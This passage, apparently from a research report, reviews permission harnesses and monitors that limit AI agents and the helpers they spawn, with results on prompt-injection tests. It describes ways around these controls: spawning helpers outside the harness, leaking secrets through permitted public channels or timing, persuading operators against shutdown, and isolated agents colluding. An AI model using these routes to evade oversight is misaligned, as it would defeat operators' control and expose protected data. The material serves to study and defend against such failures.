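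Eisenach and colleagues also had a second model review each shell call, which added about 85% more model calls and made no clear difference to the success rate. The two models still disagreed after discussion in 2.4% of the reviewed calls, and L3M would refer only those to a person. Shell calls made up about a quarter of all tool calls. At these rates, ten helpers that each act once a minute would need about four human decisions an hour, compared with 600 under Nayebi's design. But a reviewing model can approve a harmful call, and Eisenach's team doesn't count review as a security boundary.

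### Permissions and goals

L3M answers a narrower question than the one about corrigible helpers, but it does so with a working program. Its rule about grants holds at every creation, however many generations there are. Errors in how the model learned its goal don't weaken the proven bound on permissions, because Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attacker can make the model try anything. A fault in the harness would weaken the bound, and it could affect every helper at once.

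Helpers inherit a limit on their permissions. If the first agent has no access to the payment system, no helper it creates has access either, unless a person grants it. But a helper that would do anything to avoid shutdown passes the same checks as one that welcomes it, and any of these agents might still try to talk the operator out of a shutdown. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, calls this the "alignment boundary", since a limit on authority doesn't determine whether a permitted action is the right one.

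How well the limit works also depends on how narrow the first grant is. Tran-Truong and colleagues tested their system on 45 simulated attacks, in which a malicious instruction reached an agent through a document, shared memory or a message from another agent. With a narrow first grant, the system blocked all 45. When the grant also included one unnecessary external address, 30 of the attacks succeeded, even though the system enforced the grant exactly as written.

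The harness doesn't cover agents that start outside it. If the warehouse AI may use a website that rents out servers, it can start its second program there, and the harness won't check that program's permissions or count its model calls. The designers can leave such websites out of the grant. It is harder to stop the AI from asking a person to start the program, and Eisenach and colleagues note that no token controls what the model writes to its human user.

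### Leaks through a permitted channel

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a limit on permission systems like their own. Their Proposition 1 concerns a monitor that allows or blocks an action based on who is acting, the purpose, the kinds of data involved, the operation, the data's destination and the grants the permission came from. The monitor does not check what the message contains or how much data it carries. If an agent has permission to send to a destination that outsiders can observe, the monitor will allow at least one run in which secret information leaks through that destination.

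The proof compares two messages. Suppose an agent may post comments on a public code-review website. It could post a harmless comment or one that contains a secret. Everything the monitor checks is the same in both cases, so if it allows the harmless comment, it must also allow the leak.

Their experiments show the same limit. In 45 attacked workflows where agents exchanged messages over several turns, secrets leaked in 38 without the monitor and 9 with it. All nine leaks went through public code-review comments, which the agents had permission to post.

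The argument applies to creating agents as well as to secrets. An agent could use the same comments to publish code for an unrestricted helper and ask readers to run it. A monitor that ignores content would allow this too.

Designers can avoid the proposition's conclusion by checking content or limiting quantity. Tran-Truong and colleagues tried a content filter that blocked every message containing the secret. Nothing leaked, but the filter blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks required sending the protected data to someone entitled to it.

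Eisenach and colleagues suggest limiting how much private information can leak by dividing the work between two agents. One can read the private files but has no network access, and the other has network access but can't read the files. If the first may send the second only one message of k bytes, at most 8k bits of private information can leak, however much the second agent posts online. This assumes that the agents have no other way to communicate, including through the timing of messages. If each message could only be "yes", "no" or "unclear", it would carry at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, and leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take at least 162 messages. L3M doesn't yet enforce such a limit.

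### Permitted actions in combination

Harm can also come from a combination of actions that are each permitted. In Muruaga's example, an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company, so it could leak the documents by emailing them. Muruaga has the harness keep a history of what agents have done and refuse any action that would complete a forbidden combination. He proves that no forbidden combination gets through if the list of forbidden combinations is complete and the harness handles requests one at a time.

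In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, this reduced the success rate of data theft to zero, from between 75% and 100% depending on the type of work. The share of legitimate tasks the agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other. Requiring a complete list is demanding, because someone has to think of each harmful combination in advance.

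Muruaga also proves that the damage within a helper's reach never exceeds the damage within its parent's. That theorem covers only a single line from parent to child, so it doesn't by itself limit what several helpers can do together. The history doesn't fully solve this problem either, because a harness can record only the actions and messages that pass through it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them went on to act together.
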